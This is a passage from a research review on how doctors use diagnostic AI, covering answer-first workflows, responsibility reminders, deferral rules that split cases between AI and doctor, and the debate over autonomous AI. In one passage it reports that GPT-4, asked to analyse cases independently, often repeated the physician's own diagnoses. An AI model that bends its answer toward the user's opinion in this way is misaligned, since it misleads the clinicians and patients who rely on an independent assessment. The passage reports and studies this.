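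Other results fit less well. CAD marks and the marks on the breast radiologists' screens took little effort to look at, yet radiologists dismissed most of them. One breast radiologist in Lebovitz and colleagues' study complained that the marked tissue looked just like normal tissue nearby. A mark shows where to look, but looking may not settle whether a faint spot is cancer. GPT-4's prose is an exception in the opposite direction, since it did help physicians in the management trial.

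The hypothesis that the work of checking AI advice limits how well doctors use it remains untested. Chanda and colleagues' melanoma experiment comes fairly close, because it compared the same diagnoses with and without outlined features, and the outlines didn't significantly improve accuracy. But each photograph showed a single lesion, so the outlines could save doctors little searching. A proper test would give doctors the same right and wrong answers in forms that differ only in how much work they take to check. If the hypothesis is correct, doctors with the easily checked version should accept more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones.

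## Can training or a different workflow get doctors to use accurate AI better?

A hospital can decide when its doctors see an AI's answer, how they train with it, and which questions they answer in the software before finalizing a diagnosis. Most of these changes make doctors follow the AI either more often or less often, whether it is right or wrong. Very few studies show doctors accepting more of its right answers without also accepting more of its wrong ones.

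### How much right advice is worth a wrong answer

In Chanda and colleagues' 2026 dermatology experiment, some of the AI's answers came with a citation that supported them and others didn't. Physicians whose own answer had been wrong adopted 77 percent of the correct AI answers with a supporting citation and 34 percent of those without one. But physicians whose own answer had been right resisted only 35 percent of the wrong AI answers with a supporting citation, compared with 92 percent of those without. The answers with supporting citations may have differed in other ways, such as being on easier questions, and the figures for wrong advice are based on few decisions.

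Such a trade can still improve accuracy. For the invented doctor, only the AI is right in 220 cases and only the doctor is right in 60. Each percentage-point rise in acceptance therefore adds 2.2 right answers when the advice is right and loses 0.6 when it is wrong. So a change that makes this doctor more sceptical improves accuracy only if acceptance of wrong advice falls by more than 3.7 times as many percentage points as acceptance of right advice.

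The ratio was about the same in the dermatology experiment, where only the AI was right in 171 decisions and only the physician in 48. If adding a citation moved physicians from the lower acceptance rates to the higher ones, they would gain about 74 right answers and lose about 27. They would score higher overall but accept more of the AI's mistakes.

### Showing the AI's answer at once or after a first reading

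Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, compared two workflows with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist read 40 X-rays of dogs and said whether each of 33 findings was present. Eleven saw the AI's output alongside the X-ray. The other eight recorded their own answers before seeing the AI's, and could then revise them. The AI gave a confidence for each finding and flagged those at 60 percent or above. The reference standard was the majority opinion of 10 to 13 radiologists who had already labelled the images.

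| | AI shown at once | AI shown after a first reading |
|---|---|---|
| Findings judged correctly | 91% | 90% |
| AI's flagged findings that the radiologist also reported | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy on clearer findings when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy on clearer findings when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

The clearer findings are those on which Fogliato and colleagues expected radiologists to disagree least. On these, radiologists who saw the AI's output at once did about 2 points better when it was right and 4 points worse when it was wrong. Given those differences, showing the output at once is better as long as the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time, and it was right on 94 percent of all findings. But the differences are small, the study had only 19 participants, and the overall gap in accuracy was not statistically significant.

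The AI's lead over the radiologists was also narrower than "94 percent" makes it look. Only 7 percent of the findings were present, so a reader who reported nothing would have been 93 percent accurate. The AI missed 18 percent of the findings that were present, and the radiologists missed 16 or 17 percent. The AI did better mainly because it raised fewer false alarms.

The radiologists who answered first hardly used the AI. They changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, including about 5 percent of the answers that conflicted with the AI's. Even if every change had been a correction, their accuracy would have risen by less than one percentage point. They also rated the AI as less useful than the other group did. Answering first did not take longer, as both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image.

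Radiologists who saw the AI's output at once relied on it more for non-critical findings than for critical ones, which need immediate care. They reported 76 percent of the non-critical findings it flagged, compared with 65 percent in the other group. For critical findings, the figures were 67 and 65 percent. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have put more effort into the critical findings.

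### Cognitive forcing

Requiring people to answer first is one form of cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can rely on an AI. Other forms show the AI's answer only on request or make people wait for it. According to Fogliato and colleagues, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that people who had to answer first relied less on wrong AI advice. Cognitive forcing also improved performance in some experiments, but people took longer. The participants were members of the public, not experts doing their own jobs.

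The method targets overreliance, where a person accepts an answer without working on the problem. Someone who already has an answer can compare it with the AI's and notice when the AI's answer makes no sense. But a doctor who discounts correct advice is already too attached to their own answer, and having to write it down may strengthen the attachment. Fogliato and colleagues list several reasons people find it hard to reverse a decision, including the effort already spent on it and a tendency to look for evidence that confirms it. They also cite a study in which people who reversed a decision felt more regret afterwards, even though reversing improved their results.

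Suppose cognitive forcing makes the invented doctor 10 percentage points less likely to accept either useful or harmful advice. The doctor then accepts 30 percent of the useful advice and 10 percent of the harmful advice, and the score falls from 816 to 800. Even if cognitive forcing stopped this doctor from accepting any harmful advice, it would prevent only 12 wrong answers, so the score would still fall if acceptance of useful advice dropped by more than about 5 percentage points.

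*Augmentation or erosion?* proposes that doctors list possible diagnoses before consulting a chatbot, but describes this safeguard as untested. Listing diagnoses first makes more sense when the AI is often wrong, as Prof. Valmed was in the ALLIANCE trial. Even if it preserves doctors' reasoning skills, it could reduce accuracy today when the chatbot is better than they are.

### A chatbot built to give a first or second opinion

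In the 2024 diagnosis trial, physicians had to decide what to ask GPT-4. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) removed most of that choice by giving GPT-4 standing instructions to act as a diagnostic partner and having physicians paste in the whole case. The system listed five ranked diagnoses and seven next steps. It could then show where it and the physician agreed and disagreed, briefly critique each diagnosis, and invite questions.

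The 70 participants, nearly all in internal medicine, had an hour for up to six cases. The cases and the 19-point scoring scheme were the same as in the 2024 trial. In the first-opinion group, 27 physicians saw the AI's analysis before giving their own answers. In the second-opinion group, 43 physicians first answered using their usual references. They then pasted the case and their answers into the AI, read its response, and either revised their answers or kept them.

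| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with usual references only | 75% |
| AI as second opinion | 82% |
| AI as first opinion | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The 75 percent comes from the second-opinion group's own first answers, so some of that group's 7-point gain could come from taking a second look, as in Chanda and colleagues' dermatology study. The first-opinion group had no second look, but its gain is measured against different physicians.

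The 3-point difference between the two AI groups was not statistically significant (interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps, the answers most likely to affect a patient's care, the first-opinion group scored 8.9 points higher (interval 1.1 to 16). Spitzer and colleagues cite earlier research that similarly found suggestions helped mainly doctors who had not yet formed a hypothesis.

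The second-opinion group may also have received weaker advice. GPT-4 was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering the physician's answers, but it didn't always do so. In a sample of 29 cases per group, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48 percent of second-opinion cases, compared with 3 percent of cases where the AI hadn't seen the physician's answers. Since the AI listed five diagnoses, repeating all three left room for only two new ones. The sample was small, but the pattern fits Lopez and colleagues' finding that a clinician's input can pull a model toward the clinician's opinion. Software could avoid the problem by running the AI on the case without the physician's answers, then showing the result once the physician has answered.

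After reading the second opinion, physicians scored higher on the diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lower in 12. They gained 102 points in total and lost 13. The scores don't show whether the AI was right in each case, so some of the 12 declines could reflect wrong advice, and some could be physicians changing their minds for their own reasons.

### Advice during or after a specialist's own reasoning

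Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, tested PULSE, a system built on an LLM trained for medical reasoning, on 82 difficult cases in endocrinology, the study of hormone disorders. PULSE proposes diagnoses over several rounds, keeps the most consistent ones, searches the PubMed database of medical papers for each, and then gives a final ranked list.

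PULSE put the right diagnosis first in 47 of the 82 cases, or 57 percent. Junior specialists working alone did so in 35 percent, residents in 23 percent and the one senior specialist in 66 percent. Five junior specialists then reviewed PULSE's output and could change their diagnoses. Another three junior specialists and three residents had the output from the start. The following ranges for individual doctors are inferred from the published percentages.

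| | Advice after the doctor's own diagnosis | Advice during the doctor's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis first | 48–56% | 45–62% |
| Doctor wrong when PULSE was right | 4–10 of 47 cases | 6–20 of 47 cases |
| Doctor right when PULSE was wrong | 0–3 of 35 cases | 3–14 of 35 cases |

Specialists who diagnosed first and then saw PULSE's advice almost always ended up agreeing with it. They adopted or already shared most of its correct answers, but when it was wrong they rarely did better. Doctors who had the advice from the start used fewer of its correct answers and made fewer of its mistakes.

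This is the opposite of what Fogliato and colleagues found, where answering first made veterinary radiologists ignore the AI. One reason may be that the specialists were wrong about two-thirds of the time on their own, so they had less reason to defend a first answer, while the radiologists missed no more findings than their AI did. The task may also matter, because a specialist has one diagnosis to reconsider, while a radiologist has to go back over 33 answers about an X-ray.

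Huang and colleagues also used different doctors for each workflow, only five in one and six in the other, and the second group had no unassisted scores. A few unusually independent doctors could have produced the difference. Together, the three studies don't support a general rule that doctors should see the AI's answer first or last.

### Telling doctors how accurate the AI is

Performance figures alone may not be enough to get doctors to use accurate AI better. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study gave the AI little weight even after reading about its performance and seeing 50 examples of its output. Accuracy figures also made no significant difference to the GPs in Pálfi and colleagues' experiment.

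One reason may be that an accuracy figure doesn't tell doctors when to change their minds. To use the AI well, a radiologist also needs to know how often it is right when the two disagree, and how much of the AI's evidence the radiologist has already seen. Fifty examples can't teach this, because 50 typical cases for the invented doctor would include about 11 in which only the AI is right and 3 in which only the doctor is, and three are far too few to show what kinds of mistakes the AI makes.

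Practice on disagreements alone would be quicker. Fifty such cases would include about 39 where the AI is right and 11 where the doctor is. For each case, the doctor would give an answer, see the AI's, commit to a final answer, and then learn the correct one. The trainer would have to explain that this practice set overstates how often the AI is wrong, since it errs in 21 percent of disagreements but only 10 percent of all cases.

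The evidence that such feedback works is still thin, and consists mainly of the tentative association that Berger and colleagues found.

### Trials with physicians who had AI training

General training in AI doesn't seem to protect physicians from bad AI advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial that compared wrong advice from an LLM with error-free advice. Its 2025 protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists 50 participants in two groups. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the participants' AI literacy did not prevent them from accepting the LLM's output uncritically (automation bias).

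The trial shows that AI training isn't enough, but it can't show whether training helps, because all the physicians had been trained. They might have followed even more wrong advice without it. The comparison also measures only the harm from wrong advice, so a course that made physicians suspicious of all AI advice could do well on it while making underreliance worse.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), a later trial from Lahore University of Management Sciences, tests an on-screen prompt that combines the AI's baseline accuracy with a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. If the colours track whether the advice is right, which many confidence displays don't, they could help doctors both reject wrong advice and accept correct advice. However, the trial's registered aim is again to reduce automation bias.

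A trial could test whether training gets doctors to use accurate AI better by assigning the training at random, recording each physician's first answer, and giving both groups the same mix of right and wrong advice.

### A reminder of responsibility when doctor and AI disagree

Liu and Wu, in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (2026), report what may be the most selective effect of any intervention covered here. They gave 96 Chinese physicians ten written cases from a medical licensing exam. The physicians diagnosed each case, saw GPT-5.2's diagnosis and reasons, and could revise their own diagnosis if the two differed. Liu and Wu randomly assigned what the physicians read about responsibility for the result.

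| What the physicians read | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| No statement about responsibility | 59.2% |
| Physician fully responsible | 59.6% |
| Physician and AI developers equally responsible | 49.6% |
| Reminder of responsibility when physician and AI disagreed | 71.7% |

First answers were about equally accurate in all four groups. The equal-responsibility and reminder groups agreed with the AI and revised their answers more often than the other two. The first two revised about equally often, but the reminder group finished 22 points ahead of the equal-responsibility group, which suggests that its revisions were better.

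The result needs replication before anyone relies on it. The equal-responsibility group revised its answers often but scored lowest, even though revising more often should help if GPT-5.2 was usually right. Either GPT-5.2 made many mistakes, which would be surprising on licensing-exam questions, or there is another explanation. Liu and Wu don't report GPT-5.2's score or separate physicians' responses to correct advice from their responses to incorrect advice. Each group had only 24 physicians, and they weren't blinded to what they had read about responsibility. Liu and Wu also warn that reminders could lose their effect as doctors get used to them.

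### Has anything closed the gap with the AI alone?

The first-opinion group in Everett and colleagues' trial came closest to matching the AI's score in a randomized comparison of physicians. The AI alone scored 12 points above unassisted physicians, and the first-opinion group scored about 10 points above them. In the 2024 trial, physicians using ordinary ChatGPT gained 2 points, while GPT-4 alone was 16 to 18 points ahead.

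The remaining 2-point gap was not statistically significant, but the true gap could be larger. GPT-4's score came from only 30 answers. It didn't rank its seven next steps, so the graders counted the first three, which may not have been its best. Its average score was 87 percent, but its median was 89.5 percent, which is probably the source of the 90 percent in the paper's abstract.

Everett and colleagues credit the design of their system, since GPT-4 alone did about as well in both trials. That rules out a much better model as the explanation, but the physicians' experience with AI could also have mattered, since 32 percent of those in the 2024 trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8 percent in the new one. The new trial had no group using ordinary ChatGPT, so we can't tell how much each factor contributed. The small gap also doesn't show that the physicians used better judgment,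 since copying the AI's answers would have closed it too.

Teams have occasionally beaten the AI without any special workflow. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomized trial with 68 students, those using ChatGPT-4o got 77.5 percent of diagnoses right, compared with 32.4 percent for those without it, and did better than ChatGPT-4o alone. But the trial used only three cases, so a single case that was unusually hard for ChatGPT-4o could explain its lower score. In Huang and colleagues' study, the best resident with PULSE got 51 of 82 cases right, four more than PULSE alone, but some of the other ten assisted doctors scored well below PULSE.

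None of these experiments followed doctors long enough to see whether the gains lasted; in Everett and colleagues' study, the physicians worked for an hour. Longer-term evidence comes from live practice. In Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues' blood-clot study, the rejection rate fell over time, which could mean better judgment or just more deference.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) followed clinicians who used AI Consult, a tool that checks their decisions during real visits and shows a red alert when it finds a serious problem. Over time, these clinicians triggered fewer red alerts on the tool's first check, which suggests they had learned to avoid common mistakes without being alerted. But the alerts are the AI's own judgments, so the drop could also mean that clinicians had only learned how to keep the tool from showing one. The clinicians who left the most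 red alerts unresolved got worse again toward the end of the active deployment period, and the researchers suspect they had disengaged from the tool.

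## Can cases be divided so that the AI or the doctor decides alone?

Every workflow in the previous section asked doctors to weigh the AI's answer against their own, and few made doctors noticeably better at it. Selective deferral avoids this problem by sending each case to the AI, the doctor or both, depending on who is likely to do best. On past cases, such rules have often outperformed both the doctor and the AI. There is much less evidence on how they work in practice.

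### How a deferral rule works

Building a rule takes past cases with known answers and four steps:

1. Run the AI on the cases and record its score for each one.
2. For each range of scores, estimate how often the AI, the unassisted doctor and the assisted doctor are right.
3. Assign each range to the cheapest option that is accurate enough, counting the doctor's time as well as the errors.
4. Fix the cut-offs between the ranges, then check the rule on cases that played no part in choosing them.

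The last step matters because someone who tries many cut-offs on the same few hundred cases will find one that looks good by luck.

For a new invented example, suppose an AI is confident about 700 of 1,000 cases and uncertain about the other 300.

| Cases | AI right | Doctor right | Who decides | Right under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 confident | 665 (95%) | 595 (85%) | AI | 665 |
| 300 uncertain | 210 (70%) | 240 (80%) | Doctor | 240 |
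| All 1,000 | 875 | 835 | | 905 |

The rule gets 30 more cases right than the AI alone and 70 more than the doctor alone. It achieves complementarity even though neither the doctor nor the AI uses the other's answer. The doctor also reads 300 cases instead of 1,000.

The whole advantage over the AI alone comes from the 300 uncertain cases. Each percentage point of the doctor's accuracy on them adds three right answers, so a doctor who got 70 percent right would only match the AI. The rule also needs a score that identifies the cases where the doctor does better. If the AI made mistakes just as often when it was confident, there would be no group of cases worth handing to the doctor.

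A third option is to show the doctor the AI's answer. In this example, that would improve accuracy on the uncertain cases only if the assisted doctor got more than 80 percent of them right, and on the confident cases only if the doctor got more than 95 percent right.

### What the chest X-ray experiment implies

Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best division of cases for the 227 radiologists in their experiment, mainly for airspace opacity. For each level of the AI's probability, their rule picks the option with the lowest total of

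*m* × expected loss + cost of the radiologist's time.

The expected loss counts errors in units of missed diagnoses. A false alarm counts as half a missed diagnosis because the typical radiologist's choices seemed to weigh it that way. The dollar cost of one missed diagnosis is *m*. A radiologist's reading costs $10, roughly what the researchers paid. This cost is the same whether or not the radiologist sees the AI's prediction, since the time taken was similar. The AI costs nothing.

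A radiologist is therefore worth paying for only if they reduce the expected loss by more than 10/*m* per case. That is equivalent to preventing 100 missed diagnoses in every 1,000 X-rays if a missed diagnosis costs $100, or one in every 1,000 if it costs $10,000.

Agarwal and colleagues didn't know the true cost of a missed pneumonia, so they ran the calculation for a wide range of costs. Below about $100, the AI decides almost every case, but few people would put the harm that low. When the cost is high enough, radiologists take part in about 51 percent of cases, and in most of those they work without seeing the AI's prediction.

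The division is different for ideal updaters, who combine the AI's evidence with their own correctly. Seeing the AI's prediction never makes their decisions worse, so they have no reason to work without it. Above $100, the share of cases that go to an ideal updater with the AI rises steeply. Even at $10,000, the AI decides 21 percent of cases alone, because the ideal updater would make the same decision in those cases.

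For real radiologists, AI assistance is the best option in few cases. The AI alone did even better than assisted radiologists on the cases where its prediction had helped them most clearly. On the uncertain cases, the prediction had made radiologists worse, and they did better than the AI when unassisted.

An unassisted radiologist took 2.8 minutes per case, with a loss equivalent to about 12.4 missed diagnoses per 100 cases. Dividing cases to minimize this loss brings it below that level and saves $4.90 of radiologist time per case. The saving would probably be smaller for a whole X-ray, because the calculation treats one finding at a time. If two unrelated findings each needed a radiologist 51 percent of the time, a radiologist would have to open about 76 percent of the X-rays.

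The division also depends on the reference standard, which an expert panel set. The AI looked weaker when the other participants' opinions were the standard, so using them would presumably shift cases back toward radiologists. Very few patients had an AI prediction above 80 percent, so there is little evidence about who should decide those cases.

### The case for separate roles

Pranav Rajpurkar, a coauthor of the radiology study, and the cardiologist Eric Topol have called for a clear separation between the roles of AI systems and radiologists. They made the case in a July 2025 editorial in the journal *Radiology*, according to its publisher, the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA (2025)). Rajpurkar said that the field was "stuck between distrust and dependence". Their reason, according to Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*,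 is that adding AI to radiologists' workflows does not always bring the expected improvement.

The AI and the doctor can have separate roles in the same patient's care. Rajpurkar and Topol also look forward to AI that handles routine tasks, prepares cases and drafts reports, according to RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*. Rajpurkar said of such systems, "We're not there yet", and suggested that independent bodies might certify them.

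The editorial is an argument from existing results, some of them Rajpurkar's own, so it shouldn't count as further evidence for them. Its claim that AI assistance often fails to help doctors is well supported. Whether dividing the cases works better depends on whether a hospital can tell in advance which ones the AI will get right. Kottler, a radiologist who spoke to Radiology Today, called this the key challenge. She would let AI lead in some work, such as triage, and radiologists lead on complex or rare disease. She also said that patients don't want AI to care for them autonomously, an objection that accuracy figures can't resolve.

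### Learning to defer

Under the simplest deferral rule, the AI decides cases where its confidence is above a cut-off and hands the rest to a doctor. But the rule also needs to include how often doctors get similar cases right. A doctor should take a case the AI is 90 percent sure of if doctors get 97 percent of such cases right, and the AI should keep a case it is only 60 percent sure of if doctors get 55 percent right.

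Learning to defer trains a model to make this comparison. Each past case adds a penalty of 1 if whoever decides it, the AI or the doctor, is wrong. Handing a case to the doctor also adds a small penalty for the doctor's time. Training aims to find the assignment of cases with the lowest average penalty.

Ordinary training methods can't minimize this penalty directly, because it jumps instead of changing gradually when a case moves between the AI and the doctor. Researchers therefore train on a smooth substitute, as *DeferredSeg* (2026) explains. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) proposed a consistent substitute, meaning that, given enough data, a model that minimizes it also minimizes the real penalty.

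That guarantee is mathematical, and doesn't ensure that a few hundred medical cases are enough data or that the doctors on duty are as accurate as those in the training set. The rule may also leave the AI fewer cases than a hospital hoped. In *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, an AI looked for other illnesses in patients' records. Raising its F1 score from 0.70 to 0.82 on the patients it kept required sending 49 to 54 percent of patients to a human.

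CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), developed by Dvijotham and colleagues (2023), uses the AI's confidence score to choose between the AI's answer and the usual clinical process. According to *MPD²-Router* (2026), CoDoC showed that deferral can improve accuracy and reduce workload in screening.

Leibig and colleagues (2022) simulated a similar division on past mammograms from German screening. The AI decided the examinations it was most confident about, and radiologists' original decisions stood for the rest. The AI alone was less accurate than the average radiologist, but the combination was more accurate than radiologists alone. An AI can therefore be useful in this arrangement even if it is less accurate than doctors overall, as long as it is more accurate on the cases it decides.

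Cases can also be divided by stage of disease. On CT scans, radiologists were better at recognizing cirrhosis, the final stage of liver scarring, and a model was better at recognizing early scarring, according to *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*. A system that split the cases between them cut the number that needed a radiologist by 73.7 to 92.0 percent.

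### A surprising result on the same chest X-rays

Many studies of learning to defer simulate doctors by taking the correct answers and changing some at random. Deferral helps less with real doctors, because they tend to struggle with the same images as the AI.

Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, used the public data from Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, which includes real readings of 324 chest X-rays. They trained one model to send each question about a finding to either the AI or the radiologists, and a second that could also choose radiologists who had seen the AI's output.

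| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 91.9% |
| AI alone | 92.0% |
| Radiologists with AI | 92.3% |
| Best rule with two options | 92.0% |
| Best rule with three options | 97.5% |

The three-option rule assigned about 62 percent of the questions to the AI. Its score seems to contradict Agarwal and colleagues' finding that few cases should go to assisted radiologists.

One reason to be wary of the 97.5 percent is that a version of the rule that used only which finding the question was about scored just as high. That version has to send every X-ray to the same reader for a given finding. For this to remove two-thirds of the errors when the two-option rule removed none, the assisted radiologists would have to be far better than both the AI and the unassisted radiologists on some findings, and far worse on others. Sun and colleagues suggest instead that the two-option rule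 overfitted, fitting quirks of a small dataset. That might explain why it failed, but not why the other rule removed so many errors.

The "radiologist" in this study was also a composite of up to ten readings per image, which Sun and colleagues pooled because different radiologists had read different X-rays. In a hospital, one radiologist usually reads each X-ray. The three-option rule again came out ahead on two larger datasets, at 98.8 and 96.9 percent, but the researchers had to simulate the assisted readings for those.

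### Setting a rule on one group and testing it on another

All of these medical results come from past readings. The doctors didn't know that a rule would later divide their cases, and nobody checked whether they would perform the same way under it. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky point out in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) that earlier studies of dividing cases, including a radiology study that two of them worked on, never tested the best rule they found in a new experiment. The three ran such a test, but their participants were members of the public judging whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true.

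In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements with the help of calibrated probabilities from GPT-4o. The researchers used the results to estimate *V*(*x*), the chance that a person answers correctly after seeing an AI probability of *x*. The AI's own chance of being right is *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. At a probability of 50 percent, people were right 62 percent of the time, while the AI alone would be right half the time. Below 33 percent or above 69 percent, people did worse than the AI alone.

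The best rule was therefore to let the AI decide outside that range and people decide inside it. The researchers call *V* a sufficient statistic because, once they have measured it, they can predict the accuracy of any such rule without modelling why people respond as they do. This assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability the AI's message conveys, not on how the message conveys it.

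In the second stage, 2,000 other people worked under several rules, with these results.

| Rule | Predicted accuracy | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything without the AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without its probability | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest and see its probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |

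The predictions were close. The largest error was for people working without the AI, probably because the statements that were easy for GPT-4o were also easy for them. Dividing the cases between people and the AI did better than the AI alone, which scored 73.3 percent. Showing people the AI's probability on the cases they received added almost nothing, consistent with the radiology calculation.

The best division of cases was similar in both studies, but the people in this experiment made different mistakes from the radiologists. They mainly gave too much weight to their own evidence, which had a weight of 1.6 in the same updating equation, compared with 0.8 for the AI's evidence. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimate that correcting this would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their slight neglect of the AI would raise it by 0.1.

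The researchers also estimated what would happen with a better AI, GPT-5.6 Sol with web access. People would decide 13.9 percent of the statements, down from 45.5 percent with GPT-4o. Dividing the statements would score 86.7 percent, compared with 86.4 percent for the AI alone, so the gain would shrink from 2.3 points with GPT-4o to 0.3. This forecast has not been tested in an experiment, and it assumes that people would respond to the new AI's probabilities exactly as they did to the old one's. If the forecast holds for diagnosis, a hospital could build a deferral rule and then find that a stronger AI had removed most of the benefit.

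### When only the difficult cases reach the doctor

A deferral rule changes the mix of cases the doctor sees. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays. In the training images, 3.2 percent showed a pneumothorax, air around the lung that can make it collapse. When the methods handed 10 percent of all X-rays to the doctor, these included between 38 and 48 percent of the X-rays with a pneumothorax.

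At the same rates, 32 of a hospital's 1,000 X-rays would show a pneumothorax, and 12 to 15 of those would be in the doctor's pile of 100. A doctor who doesn't know how common the condition is in the pile starts from the wrong probability. Suppose a faint line on the image is ten times as common in patients with a pneumothorax as in those without. If 3.2 percent of patients have one, the line raises the probability to 25 percent. In the pile, where about 13 percent have one, the same line would raise it to 60 percent, assuming it is as informative there.

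Pesenti and colleagues also tested whether an unbalanced mix of cases affects people's accuracy. They gave 226 members of the public 150 images of galaxies that a deferral method had passed to humans, and asked whether each galaxy was smooth. One group saw equal numbers of smooth and non-smooth galaxies. In the other two groups, 90 percent of the images were of one kind. All three groups read the same instructions.

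People did worse on whichever kind of galaxy they saw most often. They classified 62 percent of smooth galaxies correctly when nearly all the images were smooth, 72 percent when half were, and 79 percent when few were. In an exploratory analysis, people who saw mostly one kind were more likely to switch wrongly to the other answer after a long run of the same answer. Pesenti and colleagues compare them to students who doubt their answers on a multiple-choice test because "C" has come up too many times in a row.

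Overall accuracy was 75 percent in the balanced group and about 65 percent in the other two, although the groups did not differ significantly overall in the study's main model. In the invented example, if doctors' accuracy on the uncertain cases fell by as much, from 80 to 70 percent, the rule would score 875, the same as the AI alone.

Doctors may react differently. They have more training than people who have just learned to classify galaxies, and disease makes up 13 percent of their pile, far below 90 percent. The change could even help them. In visual searches, including mammography screening, people tend to miss things that rarely appear, so a pile with more disease might make doctors more alert. Pesenti and colleagues also cite an experiment by Hemmer and colleagues (2023) in which people felt more capable when they worked on cases an AI had actually deferred than when they worked on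 a random selection.

A hospital could at least tell doctors what share of the cases they receive is likely to have the disease. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky similarly told people that 57 percent of the statements they received were true. But doctors who know how the rule works also learn that the AI had low confidence in each case. They might look harder, order more tests to be safe, or assume that the AI had detected something. Agarwal and colleagues note that their radiology calculation leaves out changes in expectations.

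### Keeping the cut-offs right

A cut-off that works in one hospital can fail in another, or in the same hospital a few years later. In the earlier calibration example, at a clinic where the disease was less common, only 31 percent of the patients to whom the AI gave an 80 percent chance of disease were ill. Under a rule that let the AI diagnose alone at 80 percent or higher, it would be wrong about roughly seven in ten of those patients.

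Under deferral, no doctor reads the cases the AI keeps, so a drop in the AI's accuracy can go unnoticed. Suppose the hospital in the invented example buys a new scanner, and the AI's accuracy on its 700 confident cases drops from 95 to 84 percent. The AI now gets 588 of them right, and the AI and doctor together get 828 of the 1,000 right, fewer than the 835 the doctor would get right alone. The doctor's 300 cases would look the same as before, so the doctor would see no sign of the problem. If the AI only assisted, a doctor would at least be looking at the same patients.

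The hospital could catch a drop in the AI's accuracy by regularly sending a random sample of the confident cases to a doctor or, better, a panel. Even a drop from 95 to 90 percent would raise the expected errors in a sample of 400 from 20 to 40, which is usually enough to notice. Correcting the AI's probabilities takes the same kind of data, because the hospital has to know the right answers. The checks use up some of the time that the rule saves, and for a rare disease the sample would have to be far larger, since 400 healthy-looking mammograms might contain no cancer.

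In the PRAIM study of German breast screening, letting the software decide alone on the examinations it tagged "normal" would have spared 1,885 women a recall for a false alarm but missed 20 cancers that consensus conferences found. The study could count those cancers only because radiologists still read the examinations that a deferral rule would have left to the software.

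## Should doctors stay in the loop where AI alone scores higher?

A deferral rule gives an AI only the cases where past results favour it. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an opinion article published in the medical journal JAMA in August 2026, makes a much broader claim. Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argue that AI alone will probably do medicine's cognitive work better than doctors, whether or not the doctors use AI. A doctor "in the loop" has to approve the AI's decisions, while a doctor "on the loop" watches and can step in. The article argues that where the AI is consistently better than the doctor, either arrangement is likely to worsen the AI's performance.

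### The evidence in the JAMA article

The article by Emanuel and colleagues covers five tasks: getting information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for "some, maybe many" real clinical workflows by 2030. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes the main studies they cite.

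| What the study measured | AI | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable ratings for drawing out patients' complaints in 159 simulated consultations (Google's AMIE) | 97% | 50% for physicians |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first on complex cases (OpenAI's o3) | 60% of 377 cases | 15.9% of a 302-case subset for 20 internists |
| Correct diagnosis on 56 difficult cases (Microsoft's AI Diagnostic Orchestrator) | About four times the physicians' rate | Physicians working without colleagues, textbooks or internet |
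| Median time to the best insulin dose for patients with type 2 diabetes (a voice-based AI) | 15 days | More than 56 days with standard care |

Only the insulin trial measured outcomes in real patients treated by the AI, and adjusting a dose toward a target is a much narrower task than diagnosis.

Emanuel and colleagues base their claim that doctors worsen the AI's performance on Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis and a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies. The review found that physician–AI teams did not outperform the AI alone, which is weaker than finding that they did worse. Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors* also describes an analysis of 52 studies, probably the same one. In that analysis, clinicians with AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians alone, and some teams, though fewer than half, beat both the clinicians alone and the AI alone.

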